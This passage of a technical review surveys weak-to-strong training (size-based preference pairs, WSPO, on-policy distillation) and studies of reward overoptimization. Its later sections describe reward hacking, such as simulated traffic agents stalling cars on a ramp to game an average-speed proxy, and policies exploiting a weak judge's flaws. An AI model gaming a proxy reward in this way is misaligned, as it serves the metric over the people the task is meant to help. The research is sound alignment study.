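The best weak pairs did as well as the original ones, even though GPT-4o rated their preferred answers lower (3.98 out of 5, against 4.44). Another student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, also did about as well with the weak pairs (55.0) as with its own developers' preference data (54.8).

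However, the 3B Qwen model was stronger than the averages suggest. It beat the student on seven of the 11 benchmarks, and the student gained an average of 8.1 points on those seven but only 2.6 on the four where Qwen was weaker. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the student rose from 31.2 to 42.6 while Qwen scored 63.1, so that gain may be ordinary learning from a stronger model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the student did overtake Qwen, rising from 76.0 to 83.4 against Qwen's 77.7.

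The 1.5B Qwen model is a stricter test because it beat the student only on MATH. Across the other ten benchmarks, the student gained about 1.4 points on average, with small losses on both coding tests. This supports the hypothesis, but the gain is much smaller than the six points gained from the best pairs.

Labeling pairs by model size instead of using a judge seems to have done little harm. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label on 80.5% of the best pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9.

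### How large the difference should be

Geng and colleagues varied the difference in quality by forming all 21 possible pairs from seven Qwen models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The student's performance rose with the average difference until that difference reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off. Improving the preferred answers helped little once they were about as good as the student's own.

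Two of the pairs, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the student worse. During training, the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that the rejected answers were so much better than the student's own that the student was learning to avoid good behavior.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, also found that a large contrast mattered. For the Instruct version, the developers combined size-based pairs with pairs judged by a GPT model. The two kinds of data improved different skills, and using both worked better than using either alone. After the developers deliberately lowered the quality of the rejected answers in the judged pairs, those pairs did much better than the preference data for OLMo 2. These results are good evidence that size-based pairs are useful in practice, but weaker evidence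 about learning from weak answers, since the method works the same way when the larger model is stronger than the student.

An earlier method also made the rejected answers worse on purpose. In *MACPO* (2024), Lyu and colleagues train a weak teacher and a strong student together over several rounds. Each model learns to prefer the other's good answers to its own bad ones, which the researchers obtain by fine-tuning it on examples of bad behavior. The strong student therefore learns to avoid mistakes it is prone to make. In size-based pairs, the rejected answer contains another model's mistakes, which the student might never make.

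### A proof for linear classifiers

In a much simpler setting, Geng and colleagues prove that two weak teachers can improve a stronger student. The task is to sort points into two classes with a straight boundary through the origin. The points come from a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, and some true boundary sorts them perfectly. Each model is a vector perpendicular to its own boundary, and its error rate is its angle from the true vector divided by 180°. A model that is 80% accurate is therefore 36° from the true vector.

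Both teachers label every point, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's label:

loss = −[log p(better teacher's label) − log p(worse teacher's label)]

When the teachers agree, the two terms cancel and the point has no effect, even if both labels are wrong. Averaged over all points, training moves the student in the direction

v = θc / ‖θc‖ − θr / ‖θr‖

where θc is the better teacher's vector and θr the worse teacher's. Let α₀, αc and αr be the cosines of the angles that the student and the two teachers make with the true vector. The part of v that lies along the true vector has length αc − αr, which is positive whenever the better teacher really is better, however weak both are. The rest of v comes from the teachers' errors. Training helps at first if

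(αc − αr)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ · e

where e measures how much more the student's errors overlap with the better teacher's than with the worse teacher's. If the teachers' errors point in random directions, e is close to zero in high dimensions. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs satisfy the condition once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

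The possible gain is tiny, though. In the ideal case where none of the three models' errors overlap, the cosines are 0.809, 0.588 and 0.309. With unlimited data and the best stopping point, the student improves from 80% to about 80.2%. If training continues indefinitely, the student's vector turns toward v, which is only 57% accurate, worse than either teacher. The proof shows that a student can learn from two weaker teachers, but it doesn't explain gains of several points in language models. Its assumption about random errors is also doubtful for language models, which learn from similar text and often make similar mistakes.

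### When the larger model is not better

A larger model can be worse than a smaller one in some respects. The 3B Qwen model resisted 57.6% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, while the 1.5B model resisted 71.1%. After training on pairs that preferred the 3B model's answers, the student's resistance fell from 90.1% to 74.7%. Geng and colleagues attribute part of this drop to the preferred answers coming from the less resistant model. That can't be the full explanation, because the 3B Llama model was more resistant than the 1B Llama model, and training on their pairs still lowered the student's resistance to 82.0%. Training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered resistance, so the choice of prompts may be partly responsible.

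Labels based on model size are also often wrong for individual pairs. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked answers to school mathematics problems against the correct solutions. When only one answer in a pair was right, it came from the larger model about two-thirds of the time. Even so, answers from all three pairs of models they used for reasoning improved Qwen3-8B.

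Training Qwen3-8B on preference pairs from ZeroSearch, a family of models trained to search for information, lowered its score on a set of multi-step questions by 1.3 points. Sun and colleagues suspect that the 7B and 3B ZeroSearch models had learned from simulated search results of different difficulty and so differed in more than ability.

### Shortcuts in length and style

If the same two models write every pair, the student can learn to recognize the larger model instead of the better answer. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a simple formula for how well a single feature predicts the label. If the larger model uses the feature in a share p of its answers and the smaller model in a share q, the feature predicts the preferred answer with accuracy

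1/2 + |p − q| / 2

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone predict 75% of the labels. Collecting more pairs from the same models doesn't change this. When many models write the answers and a judge labels the pairs, the rejected answer sometimes comes from the model that uses bullet points more, so bullet points predict the labels less reliably.

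Curci and colleagues started with judged preference data made for OLMo 2 1B and replaced its answers with answers from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. Across six students, the judged data raised average benchmark scores by 2.2 points, while the data from this single pair of models lowered them by 0.4. OLMo 2 1B gained 4.8 points from the judged data and lost an average of 0.1 points across five different model pairs.

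These results seem to contradict the successful test on OLMo 2 7B, but many of the preferred answers here came from models stronger than the student, with up to 32 billion parameters. The experiments therefore often tested size-based labels rather than weak answers. The Qwen3-4B runs also used learning rates that Curci and colleagues later found were often too high for such pairs.

The evidence for shortcuts is suggestive. Qwen3-4B wrote the longer answer in 82% of pairs. Pairs from OLMo 2 models had no such bias but also gave poor results, so length can't be the only problem. On school mathematics problems, a classifier given only formatting features, such as bold text and boxed answers, separated preferred from rejected answers perfectly for one pair of models and fairly well for another. The students also learned to rank the single-pair data much more accurately than the judged data, without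 a matching gain on benchmarks. But a larger or more consistent difference in quality could also make pairs easier to rank. Putting both answers to each mathematics problem in the same format before training would test the shortcut explanation more directly.

Using more models helps somewhat. With nine models and no judge, four students gained 1.0 point on average, compared with 0.4 from single pairs and 2.5 from the judged data. Mixing only the models from the earlier pairs gave a gain of about 0.65, so some of the improvement may come from the new models rather than from variety itself.

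How the pairs are combined also affects the result. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on answers from three pairs of models at once, its average reasoning score rose from 72.5 to 74.9. Training on the best pair alone raised it to 77.2, and training a separate set of small weight changes on each pair and then merging them raised it to 79.3.

### Reversed labels that still help

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to long chains of reasoning. Fine-tuning Nemotron-8B on a weaker 7B model's solutions to mathematics problems made it worse, but training it to prefer those solutions to a 3B model's made it better. Using larger models to write the preferred solutions hardly improved results on mathematics any further, but it did improve results on science and coding. The largest of these models had 49 billion parameters, so the gains on science and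 coding did not come from weak answers.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the preferred solution had to be correct. They took pairs of solutions from a single 4B model and trained Nemotron-8B on each combination of right and wrong solutions. Every combination raised its mathematics score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the preferred solution was wrong and the rejected one was right. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer.

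That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the reversed pairs, since a solution that reaches the wrong answer will usually also contain worse reasoning. Some of the gain may not depend on which solution the label favors. In the experiments on Llama models, reversing the preferences removed the gain, so the effect of reversal may depend on the task or the student. Training on the same pairs with random labels would show how much of the gain comes from the comparison.

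## Training a strong model on the reward implied by a small aligned model

Weak-to-strong preference optimization (WSPO), which Zhu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, takes its signal from two versions of the same small model, one from before alignment and one from after, whereas size-based pairs use the difference between two small models' answers. Alignment here means preference training that makes a model's answers more like those people prefer. An answer counts as good if alignment made it more likely and bad if alignment made it less likely. The strong model then trains to make matching changes to its own probabilities.

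The method is attractive partly because the alignment run happens on the small model, where it takes little compute. It is also meant to separate what the small model learned during alignment from its general lack of ability. A small model that is still bad at mathematics after alignment may nevertheless have improved.

### From the small model's change to a loss

Let w₀ and w be the small model before and after alignment, and let s₀ and s be the strong model before and during its own training. The implicit-reward identity behind DPO gives the reward for which w would be the best policy:

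r(x, y) = β_w log[w(y | x) / w₀(y | x)] + β_w log Z_w(x)

The strong model should become the best policy for the same reward, with its own penalty strength β_s, so the same identity holds with β_s, s, s₀ and Z_s. Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by β_w gives

γ log[s(y | x) / s₀(y | x)] = log[w(y | x) / w₀(y | x)] + c(x)

where γ = β_s / β_w and c(x) = log Z_w(x) − γ log Z_s(x). WSPO drops c(x), which depends only on the prompt, and penalizes the squared difference between the two sides:

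loss = average of { γ log[s(y | x) / s₀(y | x)] − log[w(y | x) / w₀(y | x)] }²

The loss handles one answer at a time and needs no label for which of two answers is better. The small model doesn't change during this stage, so developers can compute its log-ratios in advance.

The prompt-only term cancels in DPO but not in WSPO, so dropping c(x) is an approximation. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. Alignment moves the small model from 50% on the better answer to 80%, and the strong model starts at 80%. With γ = 1, copying the small model's change would mean multiplying the strong model's two probabilities by 1.6 and 0.4, which gives 128% and 8%. The exact solution, which includes c(x), rescales these to 94% and 6%. Without c(x), no valid probabilities match both targets, and if both answers count equally, the loss is lowest when the better answer has a probability of about 92%.

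The error is small in this case because, with real prompts, training covers only a tiny share of the possible answers, and the strong model can take probability from the rest. Dropping c(x) may make all the training answers to a prompt somewhat too likely or too unlikely, but it doesn't change which of them has the higher reward.

The coefficient γ determines how much the strong model changes. When the match is exact, the strong model's log-ratio is 1/γ times the small model's, so γ = 0.5 doubles the change and γ = 2 halves it. The loss depends on the two penalties only through their ratio.

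This example uses one-line versions of the two answers to the PIN question from the first section. The numbers are invented, and each is the natural logarithm of an answer's probability.

| | A: 5,040 (right) | B: 4,536 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before alignment | −16.0 | −13.0 |
| Small model after alignment | −14.8 | −13.6 |
| Small model's log-ratio | +1.2 | −0.6 |
| Strong model before training | −12.0 | −12.5 |
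| Strong model's target, γ = 1 | −10.8 | −13.1 |
| Strong model's target, γ = 0.5 | −9.6 | −13.7 |

The small model favors B by about 20 to 1 before alignment and still favors it by 3.3 to 1 afterwards, so a strong model that imitated it would learn the wrong answer. WSPO instead uses the log-ratio, which is higher for A. At the start, the strong model's own log-ratios are zero, so the loss is 1.2² = 1.44 for A and 0.6² = 0.36 for B, and training raises A's probability and lowers B's. The strong model's odds on A start at 1.6 to 1 and rise to 10 to 1 with γ = 1, or 60 to 1 with γ = 0.5.

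### Results on chat benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues used WSPO to train the 2024 model Qwen2-7B-Instruct on the changes that alignment made to a smaller model from the same family. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 39.7% to 49.6%. The trained model also had a win rate of 47.0% on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length, and scored 7.33 out of 10 on MT-Bench, which tests conversations with follow-up questions. Language models judge the answers on all three benchmarks, so a higher score may not mean that the answers were more accurate.

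A later attempt to use WSPO gave much worse results. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) compares it with several other methods, using 3-billion-parameter models to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct. Averaged over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, WSPO lowered the Qwen model's score from 35.2 to 25.6 and the Llama model's from 26.5 to 18.1. It also lowered the Qwen model's score on school mathematics problems by 3.4 points.

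The researchers replaced the answers in WSPO's training data with answers from the weak models, so this was not an exact replication. The missing c(x) may have mattered more as a result. The small model's log-ratio can't have a positive average over answers generated before alignment, because that average is minus a KL divergence, and it can't have a negative average over answers generated after alignment. The loss therefore tends to lower the probabilities of all the answers in the first case and raise them in the second, in addition to separating good answers from bad ones. Whether or not this explains the drop, WSPO seems to depend heavily on which answers it trains on.

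The same paper proposes ConG, which uses the log-ratio differently. The small model writes each answer while favoring tokens that alignment made more likely. The strong model first imitates these answers, then trains with DPO to prefer them to its own new ones. ConG raised the Qwen model's average to 52.7 and the Llama model's to 41.6. A version of Tao and Li's method, in which the small model only labels pairs, reached 43.5 and 32.6.

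### Scoring the strong model's own answers

WSPO trains on a fixed collection of answers, which may differ from what the strong model would write. Two methods from July 2026 apply the small model's log-ratio to the strong model's own answers instead. Both work token by token. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the log-ratio splits up in the same way:

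log[w(y | x) / w₀(y | x)] = sum over tokens of log[w(token | text so far) / w₀(token | text so far)]

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Direct-OPD, in which the strong model writes an answer and each token's log-ratio is its reward. Training makes tokens with a positive reward more likely, subject to the usual KL penalty.

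Yu, Xu and colleagues first combine the models into an artificial teacher (*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, 2026). At each token, they take the strong starting model's raw scores (logits) for the possible next tokens and add α times how much training changed the small model's scores. The strong model then learns to match the resulting distribution on its own answers. The multiplier α plays the same role as 1/γ in WSPO. Normalizing the probabilities is easy here because the sum runs over the token vocabulary rather than every possible answer.

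Most of the small models in these experiments were trained with reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with checkable solutions, without preference labels. The results are therefore evidence about transferring the change that training made to a small model, and only indirect evidence about transferring human preferences. The advantage of using such problems is that correct answers are easier to measure than the quality of chat responses.

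They also allow a fair comparison between training on a small model's change and imitating its final behavior. Feng and colleagues started with R1-Distill-7B, which solved 56.7% of the problems on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Their small 1.5B model solved 51.3% after RL. Training the 7B model to imitate the small model lowered its accuracy to roughly 50%, but training it on the small model's log-ratio raised its accuracy to 63.1%. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, an 8B model that imitated a 4B mathematics expert averaged 46.5% on four competition tests, below the expert's 48.8%. When trained on the log-ratio, the 8B model averaged 51.8%.

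Another test is whether transfer from a small model beats training the strong model directly. Feng and colleagues ran 1,500 RL steps on both a 1.5B and a 7B model, which took about 160 and 320 hours respectively on the same number of chips. Transferring the small model's change to the 7B model took about four more hours and gave a more accurate model than direct RL. In a second comparison, with Qwen3 models, transfer from 1.7B to 4B only matched direct RL, at 63.5% on AIME 2025. The paper's headline result, a 10-point gain for Qwen3-1.7B in four hours on eight chips, excludes the compute used for the RL that produced the small model.

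Yu and colleagues also tried two log-ratios that required no RL. The first compared Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-0.6B, like the size-based pairs in the previous section, but used probabilities instead of finished answers. It raised the 8B student's mathematics average from 17.0% to 23.0% and its coding average from 57.6% to 58.8%, even though both small models were weaker than the student. The second compared the 4B model given a hint toward the correct solution with the same model given a wrong hint, and raised the two averages by 1.4 and 1.1 points.

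The choice of "before" model determines what a log-ratio measures. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026), which trains small models on a larger teacher's log-ratio, uses either the small student's starting model or the teacher's pre-RL version as the reference. Only the pre-RL teacher isolates what RL changed. With the student's starting model, the ratio also includes every other difference between the two models, including size and earlier training.

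### Better judgment or a larger shift

Zhu and colleagues report that alignment not only transfers from the small model to the strong one but can be amplified there. The loss itself can produce this effect without any improvement in judgment. If the strong model fits it exactly, up to the prompt-only term, then for any two answers A and B

strong model's final log-odds = its starting log-odds + (1/γ) × (small model's log-ratio for A − its log-ratio for B)

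The last part contains only the small model's reward. A γ below 1 scales up that reward and its mistakes by the same factor. In the PIN example, suppose that alignment had moved the small model toward the wrong answer by the same amounts, giving B a log-ratio of +1.2 and A a log-ratio of −0.6. The strong model, which initially gave the right answer a slightly higher probability, would then make the wrong answer 3.7 times as likely as the right one with γ = 1 and 22 times as likely with γ = 0.5.

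The strong model can also score higher than the small one simply because it was more capable before this training. That is useful in practice, but it doesn't mean that the strong model has learned more accurately which answers people prefer.

In practice, training never fits the loss exactly, so the strong model could end up with better judgment than the small one. It might learn the general pattern in the small model's log-ratios without all of the small model's mistakes, much as the students in the 2023 experiments corrected some of their supervisors' labels. One test is whether the strong model's log-ratio correctly ranks many of the pairs that the small model's log-ratio ranks wrongly. A higher win rate wouldn't be enough to show better judgment, because a stronger push toward a style that the judge likes would also raise it.

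The mathematics and coding results give a rough idea of how much improvement carries over.

| Test | Small model, before and after RL | Strong model, before and after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, AIME 2024 | 28.5% → 51.3% | Qwen3-1.7B: 48.3% → 58.3% |
| Feng and colleagues, AIME 2024 | 28.5% → 51.3% | R1-Distill-7B: 56.7% → 63.1% |
| Feng and colleagues, AIME 2024 | 28.5% → 51.3% | Qwen3-4B: 72.5% → 77.6% |
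| Yu and colleagues, mathematics | 14.9% → 48.8% | Qwen3-8B: 17.0% → 51.8% |
| Yu and colleagues, coding | 54.8% → 61.5% | Qwen3-8B: 57.6% → 60.9% |

The strong model gained clearly less than the small one in four of the five rows, and about the same in the other. On the coding test, it finished below the small expert. The difficulty of improving from a higher starting point doesn't explain the pattern on AIME. In log-odds, which partly adjust for the starting point, the small model improved by 0.97 and the three strong models by 0.27 to 0.40. These figures are imprecise because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a five-point gain is one and a half problems.

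The large mathematics gain in Yu and colleagues' experiment may be due in large part to what the student could already do. The student, Qwen3-8B, had already learned to reason at length in its "thinking" mode, which they switched off. The small model's log-ratio may have brought out this ability more than it taught anything new. The tokens with the highest log-ratios fit this explanation, since 15.7% of them belonged to planning steps, compared with 8.6% of all tokens, and 24.0% belonged to steps that carried out the solution, compared with 40.7% of all tokens. If the small model mostly encourages planning and the strong model does the mathematics, the student can outperform its teacher.

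As Yu and colleagues increased α, which makes the shift larger, accuracy first rose and then fell on most of their benchmarks. They suggest that a large α moves the artificial teacher too far from anything the student would write.

### Text the small model would not write

A log-ratio compares two probabilities without regard to their size. Suppose training raises one token's probability in the small model from one in a million to one in 100,000, and another's from 40% to 60%. The log-ratio is 2.3 for the first token and 0.4 for the second. The first token gets a much larger reward, even though its probability is tiny both before and after training. The change may also be a side effect of training on other text. A strong model is likely to write things that a small model wouldn't, so its answers can contain many such tokens.

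Feng and colleagues found signs of this problem in long answers. Training Qwen3-1.7B on only the first 2,000 tokens of each answer was enough to change its behavior over about 16,000 tokens. Training on the first 6,000 tokens moved the model further in the direction of the small model's change, but its average on AIME 2024 and 2025 was lower, 45.6% against 48.8%. They suggest that the small model's log-ratio becomes large and unreliable late in an answer, where the text is least like what the small model would write.

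The strength of the KL penalty matters for a similar reason. With a weak penalty, the strong model can drift toward text to which both versions of the small model assign low probability. The best setting differed between pairs of models, and a higher average reward sometimes went with lower accuracy. The penalty is hard to set partly because the size of the log-ratio depends on how tightly the small model's own training held it near its starting point, which nobody can work out from the two versions alone. WSPO's γ is hard to set for the same reason. Feng and colleagues therefore adjust the penalty during training by 1% at a time within fixed limits, raising it when the average reward is positive and lowering it when the average is negative.

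*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) finds that implicit rewards rely more than ordinary reward models on superficial features of the tokens, so they often rank answers less accurately when the wording changes. In WSPO, the small model could therefore give a high reward to one phrasing of a correct answer and a low reward to another.

The approach works better when the small model is more capable. ConG improved a 7B model much more when another 7B model supplied the log-ratios than when a 1.5B model did. But the approach saves little if the small model must be nearly as large as the strong one.

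### Length habits

If alignment made the small model write longer answers, its log-ratio will favor them. Summing the log-ratio over tokens can make this worse. Suppose alignment raised the log-probability of every token in two answers by 0.01. An answer with 100 tokens has a log-ratio of 1 and an answer with 300 tokens has one of 3, although neither is better per token. Before training changes the strong model, their squared losses are 1 and 9, so the long answer also has much more influence on training unless the developer divides by length.

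ConG's results suggest that some of this reached the strong model. The Qwen model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 21.7 points, but by only 10.7 after correcting for length, so longer answers probably account for a good part of the raw gain. The Llama model's gains were 13.1 and 10.2 points. Changing how strongly the small model favored tokens with high log-ratios hardly affected the length of its answers, so the extra length more likely came from the small model's original alignment or from the strong model's later training.

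There is less evidence that the small model's other weaknesses carry over. When Yu and colleagues trained their 8B student on mathematics alone, its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 26.3% to 27.0%, while imitating the small expert lowered it to 25.9%. Both changes are small. The student gained more on a set of graduate-level science questions, improving from 38.9% to 56.5%, above the expert's 51.8%.

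### Models with different tokenizers

Two models can split the same answer into different tokens. In principle, WSPO can still compare the models, because it needs only each model's probability for the whole answer. Per-token averages are harder to compare. If the small model's log-ratio for an answer is 2 and its tokenizer splits the answer into 100 tokens, the average is 0.020 per token. A strong model that splits the answer into 80 tokens would need an average of 0.025 to reach the same total.

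The token-by-token methods have a more basic problem, since they need the small model's probability for each token that the strong model considers. If a token isn't in the small model's vocabulary, developers would first have to translate between the two vocabularies. Yu and colleagues avoided this by using only Qwen3 models. Feng and colleagues transferred changes between model families, but the R1-Distill models they used are built on earlier Qwen models, whose tokenizer is nearly the same as Qwen3's. Their success is therefore weak evidence that the method would work between, say, a Llama model and a Qwen model.

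## Experiments that optimize policies against weaker reward models

As Yu and colleagues increased the weight on a small model's log-ratio, the strong model's accuracy rose and then fell. Policies trained against a separate reward model often show the same pattern. To measure it, researchers score the policy with a gold reward model, as Tao and Li did, and also use the gold model to label the training data for smaller reward models.

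### A gold reward model in place of human raters

Every point on such a curve would need a large number of human comparisons, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by taking all their labels from a reward model with 6 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained it on human comparisons for InstructGPT, an early assistant built on GPT-3. The experiment had three steps:

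1. A policy wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model marked the one it scored higher as preferred. This gave 100,000 labeled pairs, a tenth of them kept for testing.
2. Proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from these labels.
3. The researchers optimized a policy against one proxy, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

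The policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, which are now long out of date. In one comparison, the proxy reward model had only 12 million parameters, making the larger policy 500 times its size. The labels came from a strong model, but the proxies were too small, or had too little data, to learn everything in them. The strong students in earlier sections were instead capable models trained on bad labels. Both setups produce a flawed reward, but the flaws may differ.

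### The two curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and its starting model. Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and found that the gold reward R followed a simple formula for each method:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b · log d)

In both, a controls how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and b controls how soon the proxy's errors offset this gain. Their values depend on the method and the proxy.

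For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows directly from n, as log n − (n − 1)/n. This makes the first curve easy to work out. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2, it gives:

| n | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

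The curve's slope, a − 2bd, is zero at d = a / (2b) = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25, or an n of roughly 1,400. Sixteen samples give about four-fifths of the possible gain, and going from 1,400 to 60,000 loses less than a tenth of it. Best-of-n can therefore overoptimize, but in this example it takes a great many samples to do much harm. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold reward up to n = 60,000.

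The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7, a KL divergence of 7.4, where the gold reward is 1.36. The gain falls to zero at a KL divergence of about 55. Reinforcement learning can reach that divergence if training continues, but best-of-n can't in practice.

KL divergence from the initial policy is a poor measure for comparing best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning diverged much further to reach the same gold reward, and part of that divergence was unrelated to the reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold reward.

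Random errors in the proxy can't easily explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy then has a true score 1 point above average, on average, so more optimization still helps. A fall requires something else, such as heavy-tailed errors, or errors that grow as the policy's answers become less like those the proxy learned from. Gao and colleagues think growing errors were the main cause, and give the example of a proxy that overrates long answers.

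### Larger reward models and larger policies

Larger proxies allowed more useful optimization. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, a and b changed smoothly with proxy size in best-of-n. In reinforcement learning, a could be held constant across proxies, and only b fell as the proxy grew. Small changes in b have a large effect on the peak. In the example above, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises the gold reward there from 1.36 to 1.79.

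Comparing policies of different sizes against the same proxy reward model is more important for weak supervision, because a more capable policy might be better at finding answers that the proxy overrates. The larger policy's gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, although Gao and colleagues had expected it to peak earlier. The gap between proxy and gold reward, which shows how far the policy had exploited the proxy's errors, was also almost the same for both. The larger policy gained less from optimization, probably because its answers were better to begin with. The results were similar with a proxy of 3 billion parameters.

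Gao and colleagues offer one explanation based on the formula for the best policy in the first section, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward / β). On this view, a larger policy starts with better probabilities, but the reward model reweights them in the same way. That would hold only while the policy is choosing among answers it might have written anyway. We can infer little from it about a policy that works out how the reward model behaves and tailors its answers to it, which Gao and colleagues did not expect models of that period to be able to do. They also tested only two policy sizes, a factor of five apart.

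### Agents that exploit hand-written rewards

Earlier in 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt had reported a more worrying result in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, blood sugar control for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards for these environments, each of which gave something the wrong weight, measured the wrong thing, or measured the right thing in only part of the environment. They trained agents of different sizes on each proxy, then scored them on the true reward.

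As the agents got larger, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of these it fell abruptly. In one traffic simulation, the true reward favored short commutes, but the proxy measured average speed. Smaller agents learned to merge their cars onto a highway without disturbing other traffic much. Agents above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. This let highway traffic flow faster and raised the average speed, but left the people on the ramp stuck. The smaller agents' behavior gave little warning of this change.

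Pan and colleagues also varied capability in three other ways. More training on an Atari proxy eventually lowered the true reward. Finer control over a car's acceleration lowered the true reward while leaving the proxy reward about the same. More COVID testing, which gave the agent better information, tended to lower the true reward slightly. In one exception to the pattern, a version of Riverraid whose proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while rarely shooting, larger agents flew better and also scored more points, the true reward.

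Several differences could explain why size mattered so much more here than for the GPT-3 policies.

| | GPT-3 policies | Simulated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Learned from gold labels on a policy's own answers | Written by hand, with a deliberate flaw |
| Policy before training | A language model that could already answer prompts | A network that had to learn the task |
| Range of policy sizes | Factor of 5 | Factors of roughly 100 to 10,000 |
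| Basis of comparison | Gold reward at the same KL divergence | True reward after training |

The type of reward is probably the most important difference. A hand-written proxy that leaves out commuters on the ramp always leaves them out, so any agent able to find the exploit can use it. A learned proxy makes many smaller errors, and a policy that stays near its starting point may encounter few of the worst ones. The role of policy size also differs. It limits which strategies a network trained from scratch can learn at all, whereas even the smaller GPT-3 policy could already write a wide range of answers.

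A weak judge could resemble either case. If its mistakes are scattered, the GPT-3 results are the better guide. If it can't assess some aspect of quality at all, such as whether a long program is secure, it has the kind of gap that Pan and colleagues built into their proxies. A high correlation between proxy and true reward wouldn't rule out such a gap, since the two were positively correlated in most of the simulations, including several in which the true reward fell.

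### Overoptimization in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, and the paper that introduced it left open whether overoptimization would occur. About a year later, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. For each model, they tried DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven strengths of the KL penalty. They used GPT-4's preference for the model's summary over the one in the dataset as the true reward.

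With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the penalty was weak, models typically did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The reinforcement-learning formula d(a − b · log d) fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, like the best-of-n formula, fitted them about equally well.

Here the smallest model, with 1B parameters, overoptimized most. Under the same penalties, it moved much further from its starting point than the larger models and began to get worse almost immediately. In DPO, the policy and the implicit reward belong to the same network, so a larger policy also brings a larger reward model. The result therefore need not conflict with Pan and colleagues' result, though it looks like the opposite. It fits the earlier finding that larger reward models allow more optimization, but it can't show what happens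 when a large policy is optimized against a small reward model.

The models' use of length also supports this. Rafailov and colleagues found that an answer's length alone predicted much more of the implicit reward for the 1B model than for the others. A length penalty during training changed the curve but did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so the policies were evidently exploiting other features.

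### One judge, policies of several sizes

Two studies from 2026 return to separate judges and keep the judge fixed while the policy grows. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used short stories, whose quality no program can check. Its gold model was Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of human-written stories from Reddit, with one story in each pair labeled as better by votes. This model labeled more pairs, and smaller Qwen3 judges were trained on those labels. Throughout each policy's DPO training, the judges chose the better story in each pair of new stories.

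The experiments used two kinds of judge. One gave only its verdict and was trained on labeled examples. The other wrote out its reasoning first and was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded each correct verdict. The researchers kept the judge at 4 billion parameters and trained policies with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

Under the answer-only judge, larger policies reached higher gold ratings, and the 8B policy was still near its best when training ended at about step 460. Under the reasoning judge, the 8B policy again had the highest peak, but reached it at around step 130. The 4B policy peaked at around step 320, and the two smallest policies peaked near the end. We would expect this order if stronger policies find a judge's weaknesses sooner.

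The evidence for that is weak, though. Each setting had a single run, and in another run of the study a policy's gold rating jumped by 128 points in ten steps, so the exact timing of a peak means little. On the Elo scale used for these ratings, a 128-point lead corresponds to winning about two-thirds of comparisons. The larger policy may also have changed more per step. Gao and colleagues accounted for this by comparing policies at equal KL divergence, but Raychev and colleagues consider their own surviving KL records too unreliable for such a comparison.

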